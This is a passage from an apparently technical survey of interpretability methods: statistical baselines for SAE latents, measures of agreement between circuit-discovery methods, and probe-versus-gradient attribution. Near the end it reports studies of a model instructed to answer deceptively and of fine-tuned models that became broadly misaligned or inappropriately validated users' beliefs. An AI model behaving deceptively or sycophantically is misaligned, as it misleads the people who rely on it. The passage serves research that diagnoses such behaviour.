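SAEs that reconstructed the data well recovered anywhere from almost none of the features to nearly all of them. When all the features were equally common, three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. One of them, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9%, so the data contained enough information to find them. When some features were much rarer than others, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK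 recovered 43% of the features while the others recovered 7% to 9%, mainly the most common ones.

### Knockoffs

A latent can pass a permutation test only because it often fires with another latent that carries the information. *Model-X knockoffs* can rule out this explanation. In 2025, Enkhbayar proposed using them to select SAE latents.

A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent. The researcher generates it without using the labels, so that swapping any latent with its knockoff leaves the joint distribution of all the latents and knockoffs unchanged. The knockoff keeps the latent's correlations with the other latents but adds no information about the behaviour.

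If the latents x follow a multivariate normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, the researcher can draw their knockoffs from a normal distribution with

mean x − DΣ⁻¹(x − μ) and covariance 2D − DΣ⁻¹D

where D is a diagonal matrix that controls how far each knockoff differs from its original. If the latents are independent with variance 1, D can be the identity matrix, and each knockoff is simply a fresh random draw.

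The researcher then fits one probe to the latents and knockoffs together and compares the sizes of their coefficients:

Wⱼ = |wⱼ| − |w̃ⱼ|

where w̃ⱼ is the coefficient of the knockoff. If latent j adds nothing to what the other latents reveal about the label, Wⱼ is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. The researcher picks the smallest threshold t > 0 for which

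(1 + number of Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and accepts the latents with Wⱼ ≥ t. If 40 latents are above t and 3 are below −t, the ratio is 4/40, which is just low enough for q = 0.1. This procedure keeps the false discovery rate at or below q.

The guarantee depends on getting the distribution of the latents right. SAE latents are zero on most tokens, so a normal distribution describes them poorly. The method can also miss informative latents that nearly duplicate one another, because each adds little information beyond what the other provides.

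Even with a perfect model of the latents, a statistical baseline can show only that an accepted latent helps to predict the behaviour by more than chance. Removing the latent may still change little, as with the "keys" latent in GPT-2 small, so testing whether it causes the behaviour requires an intervention.

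## How is agreement between two methods measured?

Two methods can both beat their statistical baselines and still return different latents or circuits. How much they seem to disagree depends on the measure of agreement, and some of the disagreement may come from differences in setup.

### What has to match first

A comparison isolates the effect of the method only if the rest of the set-up is the same:

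- the model, and the SAE if the methods rank latents
- the prompts, both clean and corrupted
- the output measure, since ACDC found different heads on the IOI task with the logit difference than with KL divergence
- the unit (node, edge or latent)
- the token positions, since one method may score a latent separately at each token while another averages over the prompt
- the number of items kept, since a list of 50 can contain at most half of a list of 100.

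### Overlap and Jaccard similarity

Suppose each method keeps its k highest-ranked items, and o items appear on both lists. *Overlap at k* is the shared fraction, o/k. *Jaccard similarity*, or intersection over union, divides the number of shared items by the number of different items on the two lists together:

J = o / (2k − o)

Both measures are 0 when two lists share no items and 1 when the lists are identical, but Jaccard is lower when they share only some items. If two lists of 100 items share 50, the overlap is 0.5 and the Jaccard similarity is 50/150, or 0.33.

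Neither measure uses the order within the lists or the scores behind them. If one method ranks a latent 100th and the other ranks it 101st, the latent counts as a disagreement at k = 100, just as it would if the other method had ranked it last. Reporting agreement at several values of k shows whether the result depends on the cutoff.

Tied scores can cause a larger problem. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to choose the next step in a proof. They compared an ordinary model with one trained so that 75% of its weights were zero. For each circuit they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections, but many heads had equal counts. The lists had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.666 when ties were broken by the heads' numbering, but only 0.028 when ties were broken at random, although the circuits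 and scores were the same. Most of the apparent agreement came from using the same numbering for both models.

### Rank correlation

*Spearman's rank correlation* uses the whole ranking. Without ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and dᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of item i. If one method ranks five latents 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4, the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ is 1 − 24/120, or 0.8. A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means opposite rankings, and unrelated rankings give a value near 0.

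Spearman's ρ gives a swap between ranks 1 and 2 the same weight as a swap between ranks 9,001 and 9,002. Most latents have little to do with any one behaviour, so their order can dominate the result. *Kendall's correlation*, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in the same order, has the same weakness. Hanna and colleagues found that EAP's ranking of edges in GPT-2 small had a higher Kendall correlation with the ranking from actual patching than EAP-IG's did. But when they compared only the top edges, and kept fewer than 50, EAP-IG generally shared more of them with actual patching than EAP did. EAP-IG's circuits were also often more faithful.

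Noise in the lower ranks can also make agreement look worse than it is. *DifFRACT* (2026) compares the predicted and measured influence of features in an image-generating model. For the part of the model that processes text, the median correlation between the values was 0.76, but the rank correlation was 0.56. Predictions and measurements agreed closely for the strongest influences, but noise determined much of the order among the weaker ones.

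Latents that score zero under both methods raise the measured agreement, because each one counts as a match. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) therefore excludes latents with a score of zero before computing ρ.

Researchers sometimes compute ρ only over the items on either top-k list and give an item missing from one list the rank k + 1 in that list's ranking. This can produce negative values even when the methods' full rankings are not opposite. Suppose one method's top two latents are p and q, and the other's are r and s. The general version of the formula, which averages tied ranks, gives ρ = −0.89, even if both methods place all four latents in the top four out of thousands. *Follow the Features* (2026) reports negative correlations of this kind between two datasets' rankings of about 65,000 latents, although the full rankings had a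 correlation of 0.91.

### How much overlap would chance produce?

Suppose two methods each choose k items at random from the same N. Each item on one list has a probability of k/N of being on the other, so the expected number of shared items is

k × k/N = k²/N

With k = 100 and N = 16,384, the overlap expected by chance is 10,000/16,384, or about 0.61 latents. If two real lists share 12 latents, they share about 20 times as many as chance would predict. But the lists are mostly different, since each has 88 latents that the other lacks, and their Jaccard similarity is 12/188, or about 0.06.

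Kuncheva's index combines the two comparisons in one number. Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, designed it for selection procedures that return different features on repeated runs. In the form that *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) gives, which rearranges to

(o − k²/N) / (k − k²/N)

it divides the overlap beyond chance by the largest possible overlap beyond chance. It is 0 when the overlap equals the chance value and 1 when the lists are identical. For the 12 shared latents it is 11.39/99.39, or about 0.11.

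To test whether an overlap is significant, Hanna and colleagues used the hypergeometric distribution. The probability that two random lists share exactly o items is

C(k, o) × C(N − k, k − o) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding the probabilities for o and every larger number of shared items gives the p-value. For 12 shared latents out of 100 it is less than one in a billion.

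All these calculations assume that every item was equally likely to be selected. If only 1,000 of the 16,384 latents fire on the prompts, and both methods ignore the rest, the expected overlap by chance is 100²/1,000, or 10 latents. The observed 12 would be little more than chance. A random control should therefore draw from the items the methods could realistically have chosen.

A high Jaccard similarity can be uninformative when the lists are drawn from a small pool of candidates, because they overlap heavily by chance. Sheng and Fu extracted a circuit twice from the same model and compared the ten highest-scoring groups of connections from each extraction. The similarity was 0.78 to 0.80, but random lists of the same size had a similarity of 0.75 to 0.77.

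### Two gradient methods and ACDC

*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods for finding the circuits that chat models use to grade text, using the same prompts for each. The main method, PEAP, is a form of edge attribution patching that also scores connections between token positions. The second, LRPEAP, is PEAP with the propagation rules of RelP in place of the ordinary gradient. The third is ACDC.

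The comparison used MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, with answers given either as a rating from 1 to 5 or as a category. Because ACDC takes so much compute, the team used only ten pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. They measured the overlap between methods at 200 edges, ignoring token positions. The table gives the Jaccard similarities, each followed in brackets by its value as a multiple of the 99th percentile of a permutation null built from random sets of edges.

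| Model | Methods | Edges | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | PEAP and LRPEAP | 0.31 (125×) | 0.55 (5.9×) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | PEAP and ACDC | 0.03 (11×) | 0.16 (1.5×) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | LRPEAP and ACDC | 0.03 (13×) | 0.14 (1.4×) |
| Gemma-3-12B | PEAP and LRPEAP | 0.21 (85×) | 0.37 (3.8×) |
| Gemma-3-12B | PEAP and ACDC | 0.02 (7.9×) | 0.31 (2.8×) |
| Gemma-3-12B | LRPEAP and ACDC | 0.05 (18×) | 0.29 (2.9×) |

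For two lists of 200 edges, a Jaccard similarity of 0.31 means about 95 shared edges, and 0.03 means about 12. All three methods had only 6 to 10 edges in common. ACDC's circuits overlapped with the others far more than random sets would, but a researcher who used ACDC would have studied almost entirely different edges from one who used either of the other methods.

The multiples are hard to compare between experiments because they depend on the null. With the full sets of prompts and ten tasks, the average similarity between PEAP and LRPEAP on Qwen was higher, at 0.43 for edges. But the null's 99th percentile was also higher, at 0.031 compared with about 0.0025 in the ten-pair test, so the multiple was only about 14.

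Agreement between two methods is weak evidence that either is right when the methods have much in common. The two gradient methods used the same differences between clean and corrupted activations and changed only the backward pass. This also made them more likely to agree, since any peculiarity of the ten pairs would tend to affect both in the same way. Ma and colleagues saw a similar pattern among activation scores. The top 100 latents by Cohen's d overlapped substantially with the top 100 by AUC and the top 100 by how much more often a latent fired on reasoning text.

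Unlike the gradient methods, ACDC measures effects instead of estimating them, and it tests each edge after removing others. The first difference alone may not explain the disagreement. When Hanna and colleagues patched each edge of GPT-2 small with no others removed, the effects correlated above 0.8 with EAP-IG's scores on all six of their tasks. Patching edges individually in Qwen and Gemma would show how much of the disagreement comes from ACDC's search.

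A method also doesn't agree perfectly with itself. Feldhus and colleagues split the prompts in half, ran PEAP on each half and compared the top 100 edges. On MNLI, the similarity was 0.62 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.65 for Gemma-3-12B. These figures are a more realistic maximum for agreement between two methods than 1, and the maximum is probably lower with only ten pairs. On a task about Yelp reviews, the similarity for Gemma fell from 0.47 to 0.22 when the team used 145 pairs of prompts instead of 500.

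Prompt wording also affects the circuits. When the team reworded the instruction in the MNLI prompts, Qwen's new circuit had a similarity of 0.75 with the original at 200 edges. When they also renamed labels such as "Premise:" to "Statement A:", the similarity dropped to 0.52. Two methods tested on differently formatted prompts could therefore disagree substantially for that reason alone.

### Why coarser units agree more

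In every row of the table, the methods agree more on components than on edges. One reason is that different edges can connect the same components. Suppose one method selects the edges A→C and B→D, and another selects A→D and B→C. The circuits share no edges, but both contain A, B, C and D, so the Jaccard similarity is 0 for edges and 1 for components.

The other reason is that random circuits overlap more in their components than in their edges, because a model has far fewer components. On Qwen, the null's 99th percentile was about 0.1 for components, around 40 times as high as for edges. ACDC's component similarity of 0.16 with PEAP is therefore much closer to what random selection could produce than its edge similarity of 0.03.

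The right unit of comparison depends on the claim. Component overlap can support the claim that two methods identify the same heads and MLP blocks, but a claim about how information moves between those components needs edge overlap.

### Shared components and shared function

Two circuits may share many components and still perform very differently. Hanna and colleagues found that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the manually found IOI circuit had a faithfulness of 0, while the equivalent circuit for completing a range of years had a faithfulness of 0.51. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuit at about 250 edges overlapped more with the patching circuit than EAP-IG's did but performed much worse. EAP's circuit was probably missing the edge from the input to the first MLP block, which counts as only one edge in a measure of overlap.

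Researchers can instead compare circuits by what they do. They measure how faithful each method's circuit is on the prompts used to find the other method's circuit. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) writes this as f(Cⁱ, Dʲ), the faithfulness of the circuit found on data i when tested on data j. A circuit should first be faithful on its own data. Some of the EAP circuits in that paper were not, so their results on other data are not evidence about the mechanism.

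Hanna and colleagues used this test across nine tasks in GPT-2 small. Overlap predicted faithfulness fairly well overall, with a correlation of 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. But much of the correlation came from pairs of tasks with very low or very high overlap, and moderate overlap was a poor predictor. For example, the circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category ("diamonds, and other gems") had a node similarity of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, but the capitals circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.20 on the category task.

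Jaccard similarity cannot capture this difference because it is the same in both directions. The category circuit was also much larger, which probably helped it on other tasks. Hanna and colleagues tried an asymmetric measure, the share of one circuit's nodes that the other contains. It reflected the effect of size but overestimated the similarity of other pairs. They suggest weighting edges by importance, but leave open which measure, if any, is best. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* later compared circuits within the same model and found almost no correlation between overlap and transfer.

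Functional tests have limits too. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) collected 1,680 circuits from four discovery methods on fourteen tasks and compared circuits of equal size from the same method. In some comparisons, the circuit with higher faithfulness did worse on the paper's separate test of held-out behaviour. High agreement also doesn't guarantee that a method has found the right circuit. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) points out that a method could get a perfect Jaccard similarity between runs by always returning the same circuit, regardless of the task.

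### Comparing internal states

Faithfulness depends only on the output, so two circuits can both be faithful while computing the answer differently. Researchers can also compare internal states, for example by patching activations from one run into another. Feldhus and colleagues patched activations between prompts that asked for a rating and prompts that asked for a category, to test whether the model uses the same internal judgement for both formats.

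Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, compare internal states without exchanging them. They argue that comparing one circuit with another is ill-defined, because many circuits can implement the same algorithm and one circuit can fit several algorithms. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, called *Congruity*, approximates this for two models:

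1. Make a variant of each model by changing components outside its circuit. If the circuit is right, the variant still uses the same algorithm.
2. Measure how well a linear map can turn one network's internal activations into another's.
3. For each model, record a 1 if it is at least as close to its own variant as to the other model, and a 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat n times and add up the results to get s. The score is 1 − |s/n − 1|.

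If the models use the same algorithm, a variant should be no easier to match than the other model, so about half the results are 1 and the score is close to 1. If each model is always closer to its own variant, s/n is 2 and the score is 0. If ten repetitions give 20 results and 12 of them are 1, the score is 0.8.

Sun and Toneva first tested this on transformers with six known algorithms for checking whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of the algorithms sorted the list and two counted duplicates. Pairs of different sorting algorithms scored 0.43 on average, while pairs of a sorting and a counting algorithm averaged 0.01. On IOI, the average score was 0.73 within the GPT-2 family, 0.92 within the Pythia family, and 0.13 between the two. The low score between families matches earlier reports that they use different circuits, although two Pythia models had unexplained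 similarities to GPT-2 models.

Unlike overlap, congruity can therefore detect a shared algorithm in models with different components. But it compares models, so it does not directly show which of two methods found the right circuit in a single model. It also requires a circuit first, because the variants must leave the important components unchanged. If the circuit is wrong, the variants may no longer use the original algorithm.

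### Matching latents from different dictionaries

Overlap counts identical items, which works when both methods rank latents from the same SAE. Latent 500 in one SAE has no particular relation to latent 500 in another, even if the two SAEs differ only in their random seed. When the methods use different SAEs, the researcher has to match latents across the SAEs before counting the shared ones.

The usual approach compares directions by their cosine similarity. One option pairs each latent with the closest latent in the other SAE, even if several choose the same partner. Another, the *Hungarian algorithm*, gives each latent a different partner and maximises the total similarity. Suppose the cosines are:

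| | Latent b₁ | Latent b₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Latent a₁ | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Latent a₂ | 0.8 | 0.1 |

Choosing the closest match pairs both a₁ and a₂ with b₁. The Hungarian algorithm pairs a₁ with b₂ and a₂ with b₁, because 0.6 + 0.8 is more than 0.9 + 0.1. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), the latents that had a closer match under closest-match pairing were likewise those whose best partner was already paired with another latent. The choice often matters little. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared the sets of latents matched by each method and found a Jaccard similarity of 0.978.

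The researcher then sets a threshold for a good match, often a cosine of 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) also uses a stricter rule. It matches the latents' directions and their encoder weights separately, and counts a latent as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same latent at a similarity above 0.7.

Researchers can also match latents by running both SAEs on the same inputs and pairing latents whose activations rise and fall together. This works even if the two dictionaries describe different layers, where directions may not be comparable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) matched latents by their average activation on each of 50,000 images and, separately, by direction. Both ways of matching gave the same ranking of the dictionary-learning methods by consistency.

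For an individual pair, however, one kind of similarity does not guarantee the other. Two latents can write the same direction on different tokens, or fire on the same tokens and write different directions. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, combines both in an error score:

error = 1 + r² − 2rcρ

Here c is the cosine between the directions, ρ is the cosine between the activations over all tokens (not Spearman's ρ), and r is the overall size of the second latent's activations divided by that of the first. The error is the squared difference between what the two latents add to the model's activations, divided by the squared size of what the first adds. If r = 1 and both cosines are 0.95, the error is about 0.20. If ρ falls to 0.7 while c stays at 0.95, the error rises to 0.67.

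Li then tested whether matched latents had the same effect. He ablated each latent and its match separately in two vision models and compared the changes in the output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the first latent. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and SAE size, and none passed when he shuffled the matches. The error score, with a cutoff of 0.25, wrongly predicted the result for at most 1.3% of pairs in the first set of test images, compared with 3.4% for a rule that used only the latents' directions and encoder weights.

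A match rate for the whole dictionary may not apply to the latents a researcher selects. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) ranked latents by the effect of ablating them and checked how many had a match in SAEs trained from other seeds. In seven of ten models, the top 50 latents had a lower match rate than the whole dictionary, and in a Qwen model only 6% of them had a match.

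## Why do activation scores and gradient scores select different features?

Activation scores and gradient scores select different features partly because a latent can vary with an output without having much effect on it. When Gemma-2-9B reads "In Turkey, people commonly speak", it gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Guo and colleagues ranked latents for this task with FDFI, a method that uses only activations and outputs from unedited prompts. Setting the top-ranked latent to zero barely changed the probability, while setting the 23rd-ranked latent to zero raised it to 0.403, although the second edit was only about a quarter as large. A gradient estimate came close to both results. The team chose this example with a rule that required the gradient-based selection to do better, so it does not show how common the problem is.

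### What ordinary prompts leave open

Let H be the model's activation, F(H) an output such as the log-probability of the right answer, and Δ(H) the edit that an intervention adds to H. The average attribution score for the edit is

α(Δ) = E[Δ(H) · ∇F(H)]

where E is the average over prompts. Running the unedited model reveals F only at the activations that the prompts produce. Let V contain every direction in which those activations differ from one another, along with all combinations of those directions. Now take a vector ζ at right angles to V and one observed activation x₁, and define a second possible response:

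F_ζ(x) = F(x) + ζ · (x − x₁)

On every prompt, x − x₁ lies in V, so the added term is zero and both functions give the same output. Every correlation, difference of class means and probe coefficient is therefore the same for both. But the second function has the gradient ∇F + ζ, so its attribution score is α(Δ) + ū · ζ, where ū is the average edit. If any part of ū lies outside V, we can choose ζ to produce any score. The effect of the full intervention also shifts by ū · ζ.

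In one of Guo and colleagues' examples, an activation has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, that are always equal, and the output is F(x) = x₂. The output rises by 1 whenever x₁ does, so a probe on x₁ predicts that steering x₁ by 1 will change the output by 1. The true change is 0, because the output depends only on x₂. A model with the output x₁ would produce the same data, but steering would change its output by 1. With the output x₂ + t(x₁ − x₂), the data would again be the same, and the change would be t.

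This result depends on the assumption that if a response function is possible, so is that function plus any linear function and a constant. A researcher who could rule out some of these additions, perhaps by knowing that the model's output doesn't depend on x₁, could narrow down the effect. A researcher with access to the model's weights can instead compute the gradient, which gives the slope that the prompts don't determine.

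The argument also requires the average edit to lie partly outside V. If activations on natural text varied in every direction, there would be no ζ to add and the argument would not apply. Guo and colleagues make no claim about natural text as a whole. In their test data, each group of comparable prompts had at most eleven members, so its activations varied in at most ten independent directions. In the median case, more than 99.9% of the steering edit's length lay outside those directions, which is almost inevitable with so few prompts and so many dimensions. Activation scores computed from thousands of varied prompts may leave fewer directions uncovered, but they can still be misleading in other ways.

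### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

A linear probe predicts the effect of an edit by multiplying its slope by the average change in its input. Guo and colleagues call this prediction ρ(Δ) and show that its distance from the attribution score splits exactly into three terms:

ρ(Δ) − α(Δ) = s + c − e

The term s comes from curvature in the response, c from other activations that vary with the one the probe reads, and e from edits whose size varies with the model's sensitivity. Each of the small examples isolates one term.

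| Activations on the prompts | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution score | Nonzero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | x³ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | s = −2 |
| Two coordinates, always equal | x₂ | Add 1 to x₁ | 1 | 0 | c = 1 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | x²/4 | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | e = −0.5 |

The curvature term arises because the probe fits one straight line across the prompts, while the gradient is the slope at each prompt. In the first row, the line through the two points has a slope of 1, but x³ has a slope of 3 at both points. Suppose an SAE latent is inactive on prompts that the model gets wrong and active on prompts that it answers correctly with near certainty. The line between the two groups is steep, but the log-probability is already close to its maximum on the second group, so the gradient there is close to zero.

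The second term is omitted-variable bias. A latent for "Turkey" may fire together with latents for countries or languages, so a probe on that one latent also captures their effects. Leaving out token positions causes the same bias. A probe that reads only the last token predicts no change from ablating a latent that fires only on the word "Turkey", whatever effect the ablation has.

The third term, the covariance, matters for ablation because the size of the edit on each prompt equals the latent's activation there. If a latent fires on only a few prompts, and the output is most sensitive to it on those prompts, multiplying the average edit by the average gradient underestimates the size of the effect. In the third row of the table, that product is −1 × 0.5 = −0.5, while the average of the individual products is (0 × 0 + (−2) × 1)/2 = −1. For the latents that FDFI selected, the covariance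 was larger than the product of the averages in 17% to 52% of cases, depending on the model. Steering by a fixed amount makes the covariance zero.

The probe can disagree with the gradient and still be right about the full intervention. In the third row, ablation lowers the output from 1 to 0 on half the prompts and changes nothing on the rest, so the true average effect is −0.5. The probe predicts this exactly, but the attribution score is twice as large as it should be because the curve is steeper at 2 than its average slope between 0 and 2. The decomposition measures the distance from a first-order estimate, so the researchers also had to compare both predictions with real interventions.

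### Tests on four models

They used one SAE for each of four models and eleven tasks, such as naming capitals, completing IOI sentences and adding numbers. Within each task, they grouped prompts by answer and length. A probe fitted to a whole task would mostly have learned to tell those groups apart, since differences between groups made up a median of 63% to 82% of its coefficient.

The table covers the latents that FDFI selected for each task. The first percentage compares the gradient's estimate of the effect of steering at the last token with the effect that the probe's coefficient implies. The other rows compare the predicted and measured effects of setting one latent at a time to zero.

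| | GPT-2 small | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of latent and task | 46 | 230 | 457 | 23 |
| Attribution as a share of the probe coefficient (median) | 4.6% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 3.2% |
| Correct sign of ablation effect, gradient | 92% | 91% | 93% | 97% |
| Correct sign of ablation effect, probe | 21% | 22% | 17% | 35% |
| Correlation with ablation effect, gradient | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
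| Correlation with ablation effect, probe | 0.24 | 0.20 | −0.05 | 0.42 |

Noise could inflate the probe coefficients, so the team simulated the case where the true coefficients equalled the attribution scores. Noise alone would have given median shares of about 7% to 23%, well above the observed 2.8% to 4.6%.

The probe's sign accuracy looks worse than random guessing, which would be right about half the time, because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong and the probe read only the last token. In 213 of the 756 pairs, the latent never fired on that token but still had a non-negligible attribution score. They later fitted probes to averages over all prompt tokens, which removed nearly all of these cases. The attribution scores were still typically only 6% to 30% of the size these probes predicted, and their signs differed from the predictions in 16% to 54% of cases. The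 choice of token therefore explains some of the low sign accuracy, but not the probes' general overestimate of the scores' size.

The researchers first steered the latents with the largest probe coefficients, pushing each by a quarter of its standard deviation. The attribution score was closer to the measured effect than the coefficient in all 380 cases. But these pushes typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, so the close match mainly confirms that the calculation was correct.

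The attribution score predicts the effect of steering less accurately when the push is larger. When FDFI's latents were steered by the largest activation each had reached on the test prompts, the score was off by more than half its size for 4% to 24% of them, depending on the model. At five times that strength, the share rose to between 65% and 74%. The score was still closer to the actual effect than the probe coefficient in at least 95% of cases, but neither reliably predicted the effect's size.

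The ranking of latents got worse in the same way. For 28 combinations of model and task, the researchers checked which score ranked the latent with the largest steering effect per unit first. Picking at random would find that latent in about 3 of the 28.

| Steering strength | Attribution score | FDFI | Probe coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| One standard deviation | 28 | 4 | 2 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
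| Five times the maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 |

### Sensitivity without activity

Two scores can also differ because one includes how strongly a latent fires and the other does not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, compared two rankings that both leave this out. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer factual questions deceptively, with "True" or "False", and used an existing probe that separates true from false statements in the model's activations. For each of 16,384 latents they computed:

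- **probe alignment**, |w · d|, where w is the probe's direction and d the latent's direction;
- **gradient sensitivity**, the average size of the gradient of logit(True) − logit(False) with respect to the latent's activation.

Probe alignment measures how much the probe's output would change per unit of the latent, and gradient sensitivity measures how much the model's answer would change. Probe alignment is therefore not quite an activation score, although it comes from a probe trained on activations. Gradient sensitivity is not an attribution score because it includes no change in activation.

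The two lists shared 12 of their top 100 latents, compared with 0.61 expected by chance, and the full rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.10. Ablating 16 latents that ranked highly on both lists flipped the model's answer on 13% of statements, and ablating 54 flipped it on 27%. Sets of the same size that ranked highly only for the probe flipped about 6%, and random sets about 1%. Every answer was still a valid "True" or "False". When the researchers made the rankings from half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap between shared and probe-only latents narrowed. Shared latents flipped 12.2% of answers, probe-only latents 8.5%, and random ones 1.0%.

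In the next test, the researchers also used the probe in a third way, training a *mask* (a set of weights on the latents) to reproduce the probe's output from as few latents as possible. Each latent's contribution to that output was its activation multiplied by its alignment, so the mask favoured latents that fired. The table gives averages over five random seeds, with 16 latents in every set.

| Latents ablated | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's output |
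|---|---|---|
| Mask | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both lists | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Highest probe alignment | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Highest gradient sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The latents with the highest gradients did no better than those most aligned with the probe. The mask, which didn't use the model's gradients, did best and came close to the 18.1% from removing the probe's whole direction. Some of the latents with large gradients may have been inactive. Ranking by the size of the gradient also ignores its sign, so the ablated latents can push the answer in opposite directions. This may be why the share of flipped answers peaked at 31% with 96 shared latents and fell to 10% with all 126.

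Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the overlap of the two lists works because it keeps latents that are both active and aligned. This explanation is doubtful, because neither list measures activity and the gradient ranking had a correlation of only 0.07 with average activation. Removing 16 shared latents changed 86 of 800 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The latents therefore influence which word the model chooses, but removing them did not make it more honest. These results come from one probe, one layer and one model.

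### Two models or two completions

Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared selections that did take activity into account. They needed a shortlist because a typical SAE at OpenAI has two million latents, too many to steer one by one.

Their first case study used a model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on inaccurate health information. They made two lists of 100 latents:

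- For the *activation difference*, they compared the latent's activation in the misaligned model with its activation in a separate, aligned model.
- For the *attribution difference*, they used only the misaligned model. They sampled 35 pairs of completions, with one misaligned and one aligned completion of the same prompt in each pair, and estimated how much each latent had favoured the misaligned one.

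The attribution scores estimated each latent's effect on the log-probability of the completion, relative to the latent's average activation over a large set of prompts. The researchers averaged the scores over the prompt's tokens, then subtracted the same average for the aligned completion.

They then steered with each latent on both lists, and GPT-5 graded the answers. More of the latents chosen by attribution than by activation could make the misaligned model behave better or an aligned model behave worse, and their average effect was larger. The second case study, on a model that sometimes validated a user's beliefs inappropriately, gave the same result with 148 pairs of completions. The same latent had the highest attribution difference in both studies. It fires on heated political argument, and steering with it increased misaligned answers by 53% and inappropriate validation by 40%,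 more than any other latent on either list.

This evidence is useful for someone choosing 100 latents to steer, but it does not isolate the benefit of gradients. The activation list shows what differs between two models, and fine-tuning may have changed many things besides the bad behaviour. The attribution list contrasts matched completions that show good and bad behaviour in one model, and that matching could have helped even without gradients.

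The two scores also cannot simply swap data, because both completions follow the same prompt. The activations on the prompt's tokens are identical, so their difference is zero for every latent. The attribution scores differ only because the gradient depends on the completion. A researcher could make a closer comparison by ranking latents by how differently they fire on the tokens of the two completions, then steering with the latents on that list too. Dupre la Tour and Mossing expect activation differences between models to do even worse after broader fine-tuning, which would change more unrelated behaviour.

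### Latents that reflect the input and latents that affect the output

The two kinds of evidence may also favour latents with different roles. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured these roles with two scores in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*. Both use the *logit lens*, which converts a latent's direction into scores for the tokens in the model's vocabulary, skipping the later layers. They took the 20 highest-scoring tokens for each latent.

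The *input score* is the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the latent that are also among those 20. For the *output score*, they gave the model a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and strongly amplified the latent. They then computed

P = (1 − r/|V|) p

where p is the probability of whichever of the 20 tokens ranks highest in the output, r is its rank and |V| is now the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The output score is P after the intervention minus P before it. It is therefore a measured effect, not a gradient estimate.

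A latent in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B had an input score of 0.82 for words such as "primary" and an output score near zero. Weak steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Moderate steering with this latent produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair, which matched its logit-lens tokens.

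The researchers sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Few latents scored highly on both. Someone who chooses a latent by the text that activates it may therefore pick one that recognises a word without making the model write about it.

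Most latents in the middle layers scored low on both measures. They may still be important, because a latent can affect the answer through later layers without directly promoting the words that the logit lens assigns to it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing found their effective latents in a middle layer.

Keeping only latents with high output scores made steering work better. The average number of target words in each generated text rose from about 0.5 or 0.6 to between 1.1 and 1.4 at the strictest threshold. Some of this gain came from dropping early layers, but the average also rose within the later layers, from about 0.8. However, the test favours the output score because both use the same 20 tokens.

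AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, gives a more independent test because a language model judges whether the text contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instruction. On Gemma-2-9B, filtering raised Arad and colleagues' score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. Their headline claim of a two- to threefold improvement compares the filtered scores with the benchmark's published results for SAEs, which were lower than their own unfiltered scores.

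### Gradients of a probe

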